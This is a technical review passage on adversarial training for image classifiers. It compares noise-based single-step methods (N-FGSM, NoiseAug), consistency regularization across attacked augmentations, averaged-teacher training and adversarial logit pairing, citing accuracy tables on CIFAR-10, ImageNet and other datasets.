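The weakest noise is unreliable, with a standard deviation of 13 points between runs. Robustness hardly changes once the noise reaches about one ε, while clean accuracy falls steadily as the noise grows. The shape of the noise distribution doesn't seem to matter. At 8/255 even the weakest noise was enough, and uniform noise of ±ε gave 44.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, as good as any other setting.

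Adding a random start to the noise reduces robustness. At 16/255 it lowered accuracy under PGD-50-10 from 29.40% to 25.84%, though it raised clean accuracy from 59.18% to 66.25%. This fits the earlier finding that a random start shortens the attack's perturbation, which makes the attack easier to withstand and less useful for training.

### N-FGSM, the same method by another route

De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) reached the same idea in *Make Some Noise* by asking why a random start fails at large budgets. Their method, N-FGSM, adds uniform noise of up to ±2ε, takes a full FGSM step from the noisy image and does not clip the result. NoiseAug clips its FGSM step, but the step starts at zero, so the clip only fixes its size at ε. The default versions of the two methods differ only in the amount of noise.

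Their main point is that strong noise leaves less room for the attack if the sum of the two is clipped to the budget around the clean image. For one pixel and an FGSM step of ε, clipping removes, on average over the noise, half of the attack's movement when the noise goes up to ±2ε and two thirds when it goes up to ±3ε. The training examples then resemble random noise more than attacks. De Jorge and colleagues confirmed that clipping lowers robustness at 8/255, and that it does so more as the noise grows.

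They compared N-FGSM with other methods at many budgets. The table gives accuracy under PGD-50-10 on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | Passes | 8/255 | 12/255 | 14/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 2 | 48.12% | 36.43% | 32.11% | 27.67% |
| GradAlign | 6 to 8 | 48.14% | 34.51% | 30.36% | 26.64% |
| PGD-2 | 3 | 49.58% | 38.13% | 22.89% | 9.60% |
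| PGD-10 | 11 | 51.33% | 39.93% | 36.02% | 32.22% |

N-FGSM matches GradAlign at 8/255 and does slightly better at the larger budgets, with about a third of the computation. Under AutoAttack at 16/255 it leads by 0.6 points (19.00% against 18.40%), which is less than the standard deviation across its runs. NoiseAug's lead of 2.7 points is therefore probably close to the most that noise can gain over GradAlign. PGD-2 without noise is still the better choice up to 12/255 if a third pass is acceptable.

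An independent comparison supports the claim about training time. Pan and Yao trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, using the same weight averaging and label smoothing for N-FGSM and GradAlign. N-FGSM reached 47.77% accuracy under AutoAttack in 1,941 seconds, and GradAlign reached 47.99% in 5,612 seconds, 2.9 times as long. PGD training with weight averaging reached 50.49% in 7,027 seconds. Their plain FGSM network scored 37.28% instead of zero, presumably because they kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, which can be one saved before the network collapsed.

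### Noise as a hidden penalty

Noise evidently does more than make the training images more varied. Niu and colleagues tested three standard ways of varying them: Cutout, which blanks out a square; Mixup, which blends two images and their labels; and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. At 16/255, FGSM training with any of the three ended at 0% accuracy under PGD-50-10.

Noise at the scale of the attack also smooths the loss. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel and H, as before, the matrix of second derivatives. Since positive and negative noise cancel to first order, the average loss over the noise is approximately

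ℓ(x) + (σ²/2) · (H₁₁ + H₂₂ + … + H_dd)

Minimising the average loss therefore also penalises curvature, although the program never computes a penalty. In the model with one weight, noise of up to ±0.1 raises the average loss from 0.3133 to 0.3146, and the formula gives the same increase of 0.0013. Within a linear region of a ReLU network, each diagonal entry is the variance of the logits' slopes across the classes, weighted by the class probabilities. It cannot be negative, so upward and downward curvature do not cancel there. The approximation is crude for noise as strong as ±3ε, but it shows how training on noisy inputs can have a similar effect to a gradient penalty. De Jorge and colleagues cite a proof of this kind that Chris Bishop published in 1995.

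Niu and colleagues found that NoiseAug raised gradient alignment in FGSM training, while Cutout, Mixup and CutMix did not. This is weak evidence on its own, because alignment falls whenever a network collapses, and only the NoiseAug network avoided collapse. Their more convincing result is that alignment was also higher with noise throughout standard training, which involves no attack. They also found that the network's internal features for clean and noisy images were more similar after training with either GradAlign or NoiseAug. NoiseAug prevented the four-filter network from developing the noise-amplifying edge detector, as GradAlign had.

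These results complicate the earlier explanation of the random start, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion attributed to shorter perturbations. De Jorge and colleagues calculate the average squared length of an N-FGSM perturbation with noise of up to ±kε and a step of α:

d · (k²ε²/3 + α²)

The formula assumes that the noise in a pixel does not affect the sign of the gradient there. With k = 2 and α = ε, it gives a squared length 7/3 times that of a plain FGSM perturbation. With NoiseAug's k = 3, the factor is 4, compared with 0.79 for a random start. Training does not collapse with k = 2 or k = 3, even though the perturbations are much longer than those of plain FGSM. Shorter perturbations may still explain most of what a random start achieves at 8/255, where the evidence for that explanation was good, but they are not necessary to prevent collapse.

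Noise may instead work by varying the distance between the image and its adversarial example, which would prevent epsilon overfitting, the cause of collapse that Teymourian and colleagues propose. Consistent with this, De Jorge and colleagues found that multiplying each random-start FGSM perturbation by a random fraction between 0 and 1 also prevented the collapse at every budget they tried, although it made the perturbations shorter. The two explanations are hard to separate because varied perturbations also make it harder for the network to keep a sharply curved loss.

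Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, give a third account. They observe that when a network collapses, a few pixels come to dominate the input gradient, while FGSM still moves every pixel by the full budget. The cosine between the gradient g and the FGSM direction is

‖g‖₁ / (‖g‖ · √d)

For g = (1, 0, 0, 0), this cosine is 0.5. If noise turns the gradient into (1, 0.3, −0.2, 0.3), it rises to 0.81. Mehouachi and Jabari prove that noise probably improves the match when it exceeds enough of the small entries, and that noise weaker than every entry tends to reduce it. This could help explain why weak noise fails. But the proof adds noise to the gradient, while N-FGSM adds it to the image, and the two correspond only loosely. Adding noise to the gradient also doesn't make the FGSM step more accurate, since the added entries may have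 the wrong signs.

### Training outside the budget

An obvious objection is that NoiseAug and N-FGSM train on images that no permitted attack could produce. N-FGSM can change a pixel by 3ε and NoiseAug by 4ε, which is 64 brightness levels at a budget of 16/255. If the noise and the sign of the gradient are independent, about half of the pixel values in an N-FGSM example lie outside the budget, and two thirds with NoiseAug. Hardly any complete training image stays within it. The objective is no longer an approximation of the original min-max problem, because the inner maximisation now covers the region around the noisy image:

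min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + η + δ, y; θ) ]

This would be a serious problem if the gains came from training on a larger budget and testing on a smaller one. De Jorge and colleagues ran several controls at 8/255. Larger FGSM steps without noise always led to collapse. With noise of ±ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.68% accuracy under PGD-50-10, but a step of 1.5ε collapsed. Random-start FGSM fell to 0% when trained at 12/255 and tested at 8/255. Noise without any attack protected the network only against very small perturbations, so the result depends on both the noise and the attack.

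Training GradAlign with a larger perturbation budget of 12/255 did raise its robust accuracy at 8/255 from 48.14% to 50.60%, but its clean accuracy fell from 81.90% to 73.29%. N-FGSM behaved almost identically. Apparently, any method that avoids collapse can trade clean accuracy for robustness, so comparisons should include both.

On that basis, noise lowers clean accuracy slightly at small budgets. At 8/255, N-FGSM and GradAlign were equally robust, but N-FGSM's clean accuracy was 1.3 points lower, at 80.58%. Random-start FGSM had a clean accuracy of 84.05% but was two points less robust. At 16/255, N-FGSM was more robust than GradAlign and had higher clean accuracy, at 63.18% against 61.30%. Random changes to an image affect the loss far less than changes along the gradient, so perturbations outside the budget do less harm than their size suggests.

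### Where noise is not enough

The default amount of noise does not work everywhere. With a ResNet-18, de Jorge and colleagues had to raise it to ±3ε for house numbers at 12/255. With a WideResNet-28-10, they needed ±4ε on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 and a smaller attack step on house numbers at 10/255 and 12/255. They also found no competitive setting for GradAlign with the WideResNet on house numbers at budgets of 6/255 and above.

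Teymourian and colleagues report a clearer failure on PathMNIST, a set of microscope images of tissue. At 8/255, N-FGSM's accuracy under AutoAttack was 1.90%, compared with 35.54% for their own method, SORA. SORA also uses random perturbations, but it estimates the curvature of the loss during training and shortens the attack step when the curvature is high. On CIFAR-10 the step stayed at its maximum almost throughout, whereas on PathMNIST it changed constantly. Without this adjustment, SORA's accuracy under PGD-10 on PathMNIST fell from 45.56% to 17.23%. They searched for better settings for the competing methods but found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and datasets such as CIFAR-10. Researchers developed most of these methods on CIFAR-10, so success there may be weak evidence of how they perform on images with finer textures.

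On ImageNet the benefit of noise is small. De Jorge and colleagues obtained 17.12% accuracy under PGD-50-10 with N-FGSM at 6/255, compared with 16.49% for random-start FGSM and 0.08% for plain FGSM. Part of N-FGSM's lead may come from a different learning-rate schedule, which improved it at the two larger budgets but did not help the other two methods. These results also contradict those of Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who found at the same budget that random-start FGSM collapsed and plain FGSM did not. Whether a single-step method collapses on ImageNet seems to depend on training details that nobody has isolated.

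Like noise, some other remedies add little computation. Mehouachi and Jabari start from the clean image and move pixels with small gradients less when the gradient is concentrated. This took 1.02 times as long as plain FGSM training and gave 19.79% accuracy on ImageNet at 6/255, although they took the figures for the other methods from de Jorge and colleagues. *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training* (2022) tested smooth activation functions and weight normalisation, which each gave about 25% accuracy under PGD-50-10 on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. With smooth activations, however, clean accuracy was only 35.2%.

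### Robust overfitting remains

Noise does little to prevent the slow decline in test robustness late in training. De Jorge and colleagues trained N-FGSM on a long schedule at 8/255 and saw no collapse, but accuracy under PGD-50-10 peaked at 48.48% and ended at 36.56%. GradAlign fell from 47.86% to 36.17%, and they had to triple its usual coefficient to prevent collapse. N-FGSM reached 48.12% on the short schedule of 30 epochs, so there is little reason to train for longer.

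Niu and colleagues found that Cutout, Mixup and CutMix reduced robust overfitting but did nothing against catastrophic overfitting, while noise prevented catastrophic overfitting but hardly affected robust overfitting. This supports the view that the two failures have different causes. Robust overfitting seems to come from a shortage of training images, and noisy versions of an image are probably too similar to the original to make up for it.

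### What a comparison of outputs can still add

Comparing outputs may still improve robustness once noise has prevented the collapse, even though NoiseAug matched LogitAlign. That test covered only one way of pairing the examples, and its main purpose was to prevent the collapse. De Jorge and colleagues combined N-FGSM with two existing penalties, GAT and NuAT, which both discourage differences between the network's outputs for an image and its adversarial example. Both methods collapsed at large budgets with their original training procedures, but not when combined with N-FGSM. At 8/255, they raised N-FGSM's accuracy under PGD-50-10 from 48.12% to 51.80% with GAT and 51.12% with NuAT, about the level of PGD-10 training. At 16/255, the gains were smaller, 0.2 points for GAT and 1.5 for NuAT.

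## Consistency between two attacked augmentations of an image

Robust overfitting is the slow loss of test robustness late in adversarial training. It needs a different remedy from the one for the sudden collapse that GradAlign and noise prevent. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (Tack, Yu and colleagues, 2021) addresses it by training on two differently augmented copies of each image. The method attacks both copies with PGD-10 and adds a penalty when the network's predictions for the two adversarial examples differ. The penalty avoids double backpropagation, but the second attack doubles the number of passes.

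### Two copies, two attacks

At each training step the method draws two random augmentations, T₁ and T₂, which are edits that leave the content of an image recognisable. Tack and colleagues take them from AutoAugment, a published collection of colour changes, rotations and similar edits, together with random crops, horizontal flips and Cutout. The edits produce the copies x₁ = T₁(x) and x₂ = T₂(x). PGD-10 then searches around each copy separately for a perturbation that raises its classification loss, within a budget of 8/255 and with steps of 2/255. The objective for one image is

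½ [ℓ(x₁ + δ₁, y; θ) + ℓ(x₂ + δ₂, y; θ)] + λ · JS(p₁ ‖ p₂)

The first part is ordinary adversarial training, averaged over the two copies. In the second part, p₁ and p₂ are the network's class probabilities for the two adversarial examples, after a sharpening step explained below. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each list of probabilities with their average m:

JS(p₁ ‖ p₂) = ½ KL(p₁ ‖ m) + ½ KL(p₂ ‖ m), where m = (p₁ + p₂)/2

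The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric in the two copies and is at most ln 2 (about 0.693), whereas the KL divergence has no upper limit. The coefficient λ is 1 in nearly all experiments.

Tack and colleagues compared several divergences in combination with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that already penalises differences between the outputs for a clean image and its adversarial example, and found that the choice affected robustness. Adding a KL comparison between the two attacked augmentations raised accuracy under PGD-100 from 50.83% to 53.58% but lowered it under AutoAttack from 46.32% to 43.25%. The Jensen-Shannon version reached 47.68% under AutoAttack, and a squared difference 47.30%. The network trained with KL had unusually low confidence, averaging 0.37 on clean images where the others stayed above 0.56, and Tack and colleagues suspect that this made it vulnerable. LogitAlign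 also uses a KL comparison and could have the same weakness, which a test with PGD alone would not reveal.

### What the temperature does

The sharpening step divides the logits z by a temperature τ before turning them into probabilities:

pᵢ = softmax(zᵢ/τ), with τ = 0.5

At this temperature, sharpening squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the network gives (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for one adversarial example and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for the other. Sharpening turns these into (0.91, 0.07, 0.02) and (0.66, 0.24, 0.11), and the divergence between them rises from 0.022 to 0.049.

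Adversarially trained networks are less confident than ordinary ones, and Tack and colleagues compensate by using the temperature to sharpen the predictions. Sharpening can enlarge or reduce the penalty. With two classes and predictions of (0.95, 0.05) and (0.85, 0.15), it lowers the divergence from 0.014 to 0.007, because both predictions move close to certainty. The temperature therefore shifts the penalty towards images the network is unsure about. By the chain rule, it also multiplies the derivative with respect to the logits by 1/τ, so part of its effect may resemble that of a larger λ.

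Changing τ has a modest effect on robustness. Accuracy under PGD-100 was 56.38% at τ = 0.5, 55.79% without sharpening (τ = 1) and 55.57% at τ = 5, which flattens the probabilities. The standard deviation over five runs with τ = 0.5 was 0.22 points, so the gain from sharpening is probably real.

### Robustness at the end of training

Tack and colleagues trained for 200 epochs and divided the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, both at the end of training and at the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under PGD-10. The baseline is PGD-10 training with crops and flips. All networks are PreAct-ResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, except the WideResNet-34-10.

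| Dataset and network | Baseline, final | Two attacked copies, final | Baseline, best | Two attacked copies, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40.43% | 48.57% | 47.63% | 49.05% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 45.62% | 52.36% | 51.24% | 54.08% |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.85% | 24.55% | 25.38% | 25.52% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 9.63% | 15.69% | 16.03% | 16.90% |

On CIFAR-10, the smaller baseline network lost 7.2 points between its best and final checkpoints, while the network trained on two attacked copies lost half a point. Final clean accuracy also rose, from 84.57% to 86.45%.

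The gain on the WideResNet, from 45.62% to 52.36% under AutoAttack, compares two fully trained networks. If the best checkpoint from each training run is used instead, the gain is 2.8 points on that network, 1.4 on the smaller one and 0.1 on CIFAR-100. Tack and colleagues set aside no validation images, so they presumably picked the best checkpoints on the test set, which would slightly inflate the results for both methods. Even so, early stopping removes most of the advantage without the need to attack a second augmentation.

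Tack and colleagues start from a ten-step attack that is already reliable at this budget, so their method is not a substitute for GradAlign. Niu and colleagues needed the comparison of outputs in single-step training only to prevent the collapse, and they could drop it because noise also prevents the collapse.

### How much the augmentations contribute

The baseline in the table uses only crops and flips, while the new method also uses AutoAugment. Tack and colleagues measure the effect of augmentation separately on CIFAR-10. With a single attacked copy, final accuracy under PGD-100 rose from 44.86% with crops and flips to 49.95% with Cutout and 55.18% with AutoAugment. Adding the second copy and the divergence raised it to 56.38%, so augmentation accounts for 10.3 of the 11.5 points gained.

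Earlier papers had reported that AutoAugment does not help adversarial training. Tack and colleagues attribute the disagreement to TRADES, which those papers used. With TRADES, using AutoAugment from the start left accuracy under AutoAttack almost unchanged, at 46.03% compared with 46.32%. When they trained with crops and flips for 100 epochs and then switched to AutoAugment, accuracy rose to 48.50%. This is higher than the 47.68% from combining TRADES with two attacked copies, and the switch takes no extra passes.

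A later replication suggests that the comparison adds little robustness without strong augmentation. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, reran the method with only crops and flips and reported results from the best checkpoints. Accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 rose from 46.74% to 47.72% with a ResNet-18 but fell from 50.96% to 50.83% with a WideResNet-28-10. Their training lasted 110 epochs, with the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100, which leaves little time for robust overfitting. The rerun is therefore better evidence about peak robustness than about the overfitting that the method is meant to prevent.

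Tack and colleagues found a similar result when they included a copy with only a crop and flip in a three-way comparison. Final accuracy under PGD-100 was 48.08%, compared with 56.38% when both copies used AutoAugment. They conjecture that the comparison must leave out weakly augmented copies to prevent overfitting.

Strong augmentation helps most when training images are scarce. With only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set, the full method reached 41.2% accuracy under PGD-100, compared with 34.7% for adversarial weight perturbation, which perturbs the network's weights as well as the image. On the full training set, adversarial weight perturbation did slightly better under AutoAttack (49.60% against 48.57%), but its clean accuracy was six points lower.

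### Why attack both copies?

If the network only needed consistent predictions across augmentations, comparing clean augmented copies would be enough and would take far less computation than comparing attacked ones. Tack and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with AutoAugment, using the same divergence throughout.

| Comparison added to PGD-10 training | Clean accuracy | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.41% | 55.18% |
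| Between two clean copies | 88.01% | 53.11% |
| Between one clean and one attacked copy | – | 53.20% |
| Between two attacked copies | 86.45% | 56.38% |

The two comparisons that use clean copies would need about 12 or 13 passes instead of 22, since a clean copy needs no attack. But both made the network about two points less robust than training with no comparison. Comparing clean copies raised accuracy on unaltered images by 2.6 points, so it seems to have traded robustness for that accuracy. Tack and colleagues do not report tuning λ separately for each version. Separate tuning might have narrowed the differences.

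The experiment does not include a network trained on two attacked copies without the divergence. Such a network would train on twice as many adversarial examples per step, which alone could improve it. The 1.2-point gain in the last row therefore combines the effects of the second example and the divergence, and the share due to the divergence is unknown.

Tack and colleagues attribute the result to information about an image that an attack exposes and the label omits. A photograph of a cat usually looks more like a dog than a lorry, but the label "cat" doesn't record this. In 77.45% of the adversarial examples that fooled the network, the predicted class was the wrong class with the highest probability on the clean image. With ten classes, picking a wrong class at random would give 11%. They argue that an image's resemblance to a particular wrong class is a property of the image, so it should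 survive a change of colour or a crop, and that minimising the divergence trains the network to preserve it.

The 77.45% figure shows that attacks exploit similarities between classes that already appear in the network's clean predictions, but it does not explain why both copies need an attack. If clean predictions identify the likely wrong class so often, comparing them should provide much of the same information, yet doing so made the network less robust. A simpler explanation is that attackers use perturbed images, so consistency matters most on those images.

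Another result counts against the original account. *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* (2021) penalises differences in the loss between versions of an image. The cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability of the correct class, so the penalty is unaffected by which wrong class comes second. In the same training setup, it reached 56.68% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 56.51% for Tack and colleagues' method. When both methods were tuned for robustness, it reached 57.22% and theirs reached 57.53%. Information about the wrong classes therefore seems to add little, though a test with AutoAttack would be more convincing.

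### Twenty-two passes and half the epochs

Attacking and training on a second augmented copy of each image raises PGD-10's 11 passes per batch to 22. The divergence adds almost no computation because it uses outputs the network has already computed. Skipping the weight gradients during the attack reduces the totals to 23L and 46L operations for a network with L layers, so the second copy still doubles the computation.

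Tack and colleagues address the extra computation in a footnote and a short section of their supplement. They halve the number of epochs, so 100 epochs at 22 passes per batch use the same computation as 200 epochs at 11. Halving the epochs lowers accuracy from 56.38% to 56.10% under PGD-100 and from 48.57% to 48.50% under AutoAttack. These drops are similar to or smaller than the variation between runs, so the second hundred epochs seem unnecessary.

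This is a fair reply to the objection that the method does better only because it uses more computation. The shorter run is 8.1 points more robust under AutoAttack than the crop-and-flip baseline after 200 epochs, with the same amount of computation. The fairer comparison is with AutoAugment and a single attacked copy, which reached 55.18% under PGD-100 in 200 epochs. The second copy improves on that result by 0.9 points for the same number of passes.

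The equal-compute comparison also gives the baseline training time that does not improve its accuracy. Robust overfitting begins after the first learning-rate cut, so the baseline probably reaches its best accuracy soon after epoch 100. Stopping there gives 47.63% under AutoAttack for roughly half the computation of either full run. Compared with that result, the second attacked copy adds about 0.9 points for twice the computation.

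Giving a baseline more epochs seldom helps in other settings either. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) proposes a method that uses extra training epochs on datasets where some classes have few images, and tests whether two rival methods improve with 200 epochs instead of 100. On an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100, the best accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 16.78% to 17.01% for one and fell from 15.82% to 14.53% for the other. Extra computation therefore has to go into something else, such as a larger network, a stronger attack or a second example. Tack and colleagues compared only the use of a second example with a baseline given equal computation.

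### An averaged teacher instead of a second attack

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization*, obtain the second prediction without attacking a second image. They keep two versions of the network. Gradient descent trains the "student", while the "teacher" is a running average of the student's weights:

θ_t ← η · θ_t + (1 − η) · θ_s, with η = 0.999

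Each set of student weights loses half its influence on the average after 693 training steps, or just under two epochs at their batch size of 128. The student's objective for one image is

ℓ(x + δ, y; θ_s) + λ · ‖p(x + δ; θ_s) − p(x; θ_t)‖²

Here p(x + δ; θ_s) is the student's list of class probabilities for the adversarial example, and p(x; θ_t) is the teacher's for the clean image. PGD-10 searches for a δ that increases the whole expression, including the gap between the two predictions. The coefficient λ is 30 for a ResNet-18 and 10 for a WideResNet-28-10. Zhang and colleagues phase in the comparison from epoch 100, when the learning rate first falls, because an earlier teacher would be too inaccurate to guide the student. Starting at the first epoch instead lowered clean accuracy from 83.56% to 79.46%.

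Each batch needs only one extra forward run, for the teacher's prediction on the clean image, because that prediction stays the same throughout the attack and the program does not backpropagate through the teacher. If a forward run takes a third of a pass, the total is about 11⅓ passes after epoch 100 and 11 before it. Storing a second set of weights takes about 45 megabytes for a ResNet-18. Zhang and colleagues give no training times, but a related measurement suggests that a clean run adds little time. The method in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024), which also runs the clean image through the network and makes some further updates, took 1.15 times as long per batch as plain adversarial training.

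The table gives Zhang and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. Each AutoAttack accuracy is the highest the network reached during training. The last column gives the difference between training and test accuracy under PGD-10 at the end of training, which is a direct measure of robust overfitting.

| Training method | Passes | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Training–test gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
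| PGD-10 | 11 | 83.62% | 46.96% | 42.05 points |
| Two attacked copies | 22 | 84.73% | 49.16% | 17.64 points |
| Averaged teacher | about 11⅓ | 83.56% | 50.75% | 17.41 points |

The averaged teacher reduces robust overfitting as much as the second attack does, with half the computation, and its robust accuracy is 1.6 points higher. This comparison comes from the paper that proposed the averaged-teacher method, but the result holds reasonably well across settings. On a WideResNet-28-10, the teacher raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.56% to 53.46%, and on CIFAR-100 it raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 24.13% to 26.03%.

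Part of the lead over two attacked copies may come from averaging the weights, which is known to help on its own. Pan and Yao's PGD network with weight averaging reached 50.49% under AutoAttack without any comparison of outputs, and Wang and colleagues list 49.89% for weight averaging alone on a PreAct-ResNet-18. In Zhang and colleagues' own experiments, however, the gap between training and test images was almost the same when the student served as its own teacher, and by the end of training so was accuracy under PGD-10. They conclude that most of the reduction in overfitting comes from comparing outputs. That conclusion is sound for the gap, but they did not repeat the experiment with AutoAttack, so the source of the 1.6-point lead remains uncertain.

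Different baselines probably explain much of why these results seem to contradict the earlier experiment, in which comparing an attacked copy with a clean one lowered robustness from 55.18% to 53.20%. Tack and colleagues added the comparison to a network that AutoAugment had already largely protected from overfitting, while Zhang and colleagues used only crops and flips, which left a 42-point gap to close. The earlier experiment also compared two different edits of an image, whereas the later one compared an image with its own adversarial example and used a fixed prediction as the target.

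*Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) replaces the label with a blend of the correct answer and the averaged teacher's temperature-softened prediction, both in the attack and in the weight update. As training proceeds, the temperature falls and the teacher's influence grows. The method removes the separate penalty and still needs only one adversarial example per image.

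### Later methods with two attacked copies

Shortening the attack is another way to reduce computation. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) trains on one lightly edited and one heavily edited copy of each image and attacks each with two steps instead of ten. It applies the TRADES loss to each copy, which uses both the clean and the attacked version. Each copy therefore needs two attack passes and two training passes, for a total of eight. The method also perturbs the weights, but only for the lightly edited copy, which adds one or two passes. The number of passes a second copy adds depends on the length of its attack, so two attacked copies can take fewer passes than a single PGD-10 example.

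The most direct recent successor, by Wang and colleagues, goes in the other direction. It attacks two augmentations x₁ and x₂ as before, blends the adversarial examples pixel by pixel and compares the network's prediction for the blend with the same blend of its clean predictions:

JS( p(βa₁ + (1 − β)a₂) ‖ βp(x₁) + (1 − β)p(x₂) )

Here a₁ and a₂ are the adversarial examples and β is a random number between 0 and 1. The penalty encourages the predictions to change linearly between the two copies, much as ELLE does for the loss between random points. Wang and colleagues also use a weaker attack on images near the decision boundary. If an attack with a tenth of the usual budget is enough to make the network misclassify an image, they call it a boundary image and train on that weaker adversarial example.

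The gain over two attacked copies is small on the smaller network. With crops and flips for both methods, Wang and colleagues' method reached 47.94% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, compared with 47.72% for Tack and colleagues' method, and the standard deviations were about 0.25 points. On a WideResNet-28-10, the accuracies were 51.76% and 50.83%. Wang and colleagues report no training times, but they name computational efficiency as a critical concern for future work. The two PGD-10 attacks alone take 20 passes, and the method also needs the weaker attacks, the clean predictions and training on the blend, so it must take more than 22 passes.

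*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) suggests why one attack may often be enough. It studies networks that must learn to withstand new kinds of attack over time, and defines two penalties on the logits h. One is the largest distance between the logits of a clean image and any permitted perturbation of it, and the other is the largest distance between any two permitted perturbations:

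A = max ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ and V = max ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖

Computing V requires searching over two perturbed images at once, while A requires only one. However, V always lies between A and 2A. It is at least A because x″ can be the clean image x, and at most 2A by the triangle inequality, because the outputs for x′ and x″ are each within A of the output for x. A network that keeps its output for every adversarial example close to its output for the clean image therefore also keeps its outputs for the adversarial examples close to each other.

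The bound holds exactly only when both perturbed images come from the same copy and the search finds the true maximum. With two augmentations, the distance between the adversarial outputs can also include the distance between the clean outputs. Controlling that part requires comparing clean copies. Such a comparison needs no attack, but when used alone in Tack and colleagues' experiment, it made the network less robust.

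## Pairing the clean image with a single adversarial example

Each adversarial training step already produces an adversarial example from a clean image, so comparing the network's outputs for the two requires no second attack. The clean image adds one pass however many steps the attack takes, which brings FGSM training from 2 passes to 3 and PGD-10 training from 11 to 12. If the attack finds the worst perturbation, a small difference between the two outputs also limits how far apart the outputs for any two perturbations of the image can be, by the triangle inequality described above. Much of the history of this pairing concerns attacks that failed to find the worst perturbation.

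### The logit difference as a gradient penalty

Let z(x) be the list of logits for an image x, and let J be the Jacobian, whose rows hold the derivatives of each logit with respect to the pixels. For a small perturbation δ,

z(x + δ) ≈ z(x) + Jδ

The squared difference between the two sets of logits is therefore

‖z(x + δ) − z(x)‖² ≈ ‖Jδ‖² = ‖δ‖² · ‖Ju‖², where u = δ/‖δ‖

Ju is the directional derivative of the logits, which measures how fast each logit changes as the image moves along the perturbation. The squared logit difference is a finite-difference estimate of the squared norm of Ju, multiplied by the squared length of the perturbation. Finlay and Oberman's penalty also uses a finite difference, but it takes the difference in the loss and uses a small step chosen in advance, whereas here the step comes from the attack.

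Here too, the program holds the perturbation fixed during the weight update, so training needs only ordinary weight gradients and no double backpropagation.

The penalty also limits the input gradient of the loss, g. For the cross-entropy loss, g is the error vector p − y multiplied by the logits' derivatives, so gᵀδ = (p − y)ᵀJδ. An FGSM step from the clean image makes gᵀδ equal to ε‖g‖₁, and the length of p − y is at most √2. It follows that

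‖Jδ‖² ≥ ½ε²‖g‖₁²

To first order, a small logit difference guarantees a small L1 norm of the loss gradient with respect to the input. The reverse is not true, because a confident network can have a small loss gradient even when its logits change steeply.

In the earlier one-weight model (w = 2, x = 0.5, y = 1), an attack with budget ε = 0.1 lowers x to 0.4 and the logit wx from 1.0 to 0.8. The squared difference is w²ε² = 0.04. Its derivative with respect to w, 2wε², is positive for every positive w, so the penalty always reduces the weight, whereas Drucker and Le Cun's penalty increases the weight once w exceeds about 2.56.

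All of this depends on the logits being nearly linear between the clean image and the adversarial example. Otherwise, the penalty still measures how much the logits change between the two, but it gives little information about other points within the perturbation budget.

### Adversarial logit pairing on ImageNet

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained on a mixture of clean and PGD adversarial images and added to the loss the squared difference between the logits of each clean image and its adversarial example. They argued that labels alone do not indicate that an adversarial example is more similar to its original than to other images of the same class.

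The main result for logit pairing was on ImageNet at a perturbation budget of 16/255, where training took about six days on some 50 graphics cards. Under targeted attacks, which try to make the network give a particular wrong answer, accuracy was 27.9% with logit pairing and 3.9% without it. However, the attacks took at most ten steps.

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps on the model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network gave the attacker's chosen answer for 98.6% of images. Raising the number of steps from 20 to 100 in the original evaluation code alone lowered accuracy considerably. Plots of the loss around test images showed that pairing sometimes made the surface bumpier, so the attack took longer but still succeeded.

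Kannan and colleagues accepted this result but replied that their published figures came from other, unreleased models. The evaluation therefore disproves robustness only for the released model. It also leaves open whether pairing helps when the network is also trained on adversarial examples, the version Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained their own networks to address that question in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018). The table gives accuracy at 16/255 under a weak attack (10 steps from one start) and a strong one (400 steps from each of 100 starts). The attacks on Tiny ImageNet are targeted. "Mixed" means that half of the training images are adversarial.

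| Dataset and training | Weak attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, mixed | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-10, mixed, with pairing | 21.8% | 10.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, mixed | 25.1% | 9.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, mixed, with pairing | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial only | 25.5% | 16.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial only, with pairing | 25.4% | 16.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, model released by Kannan and colleagues | 31.8% | 3.6% |

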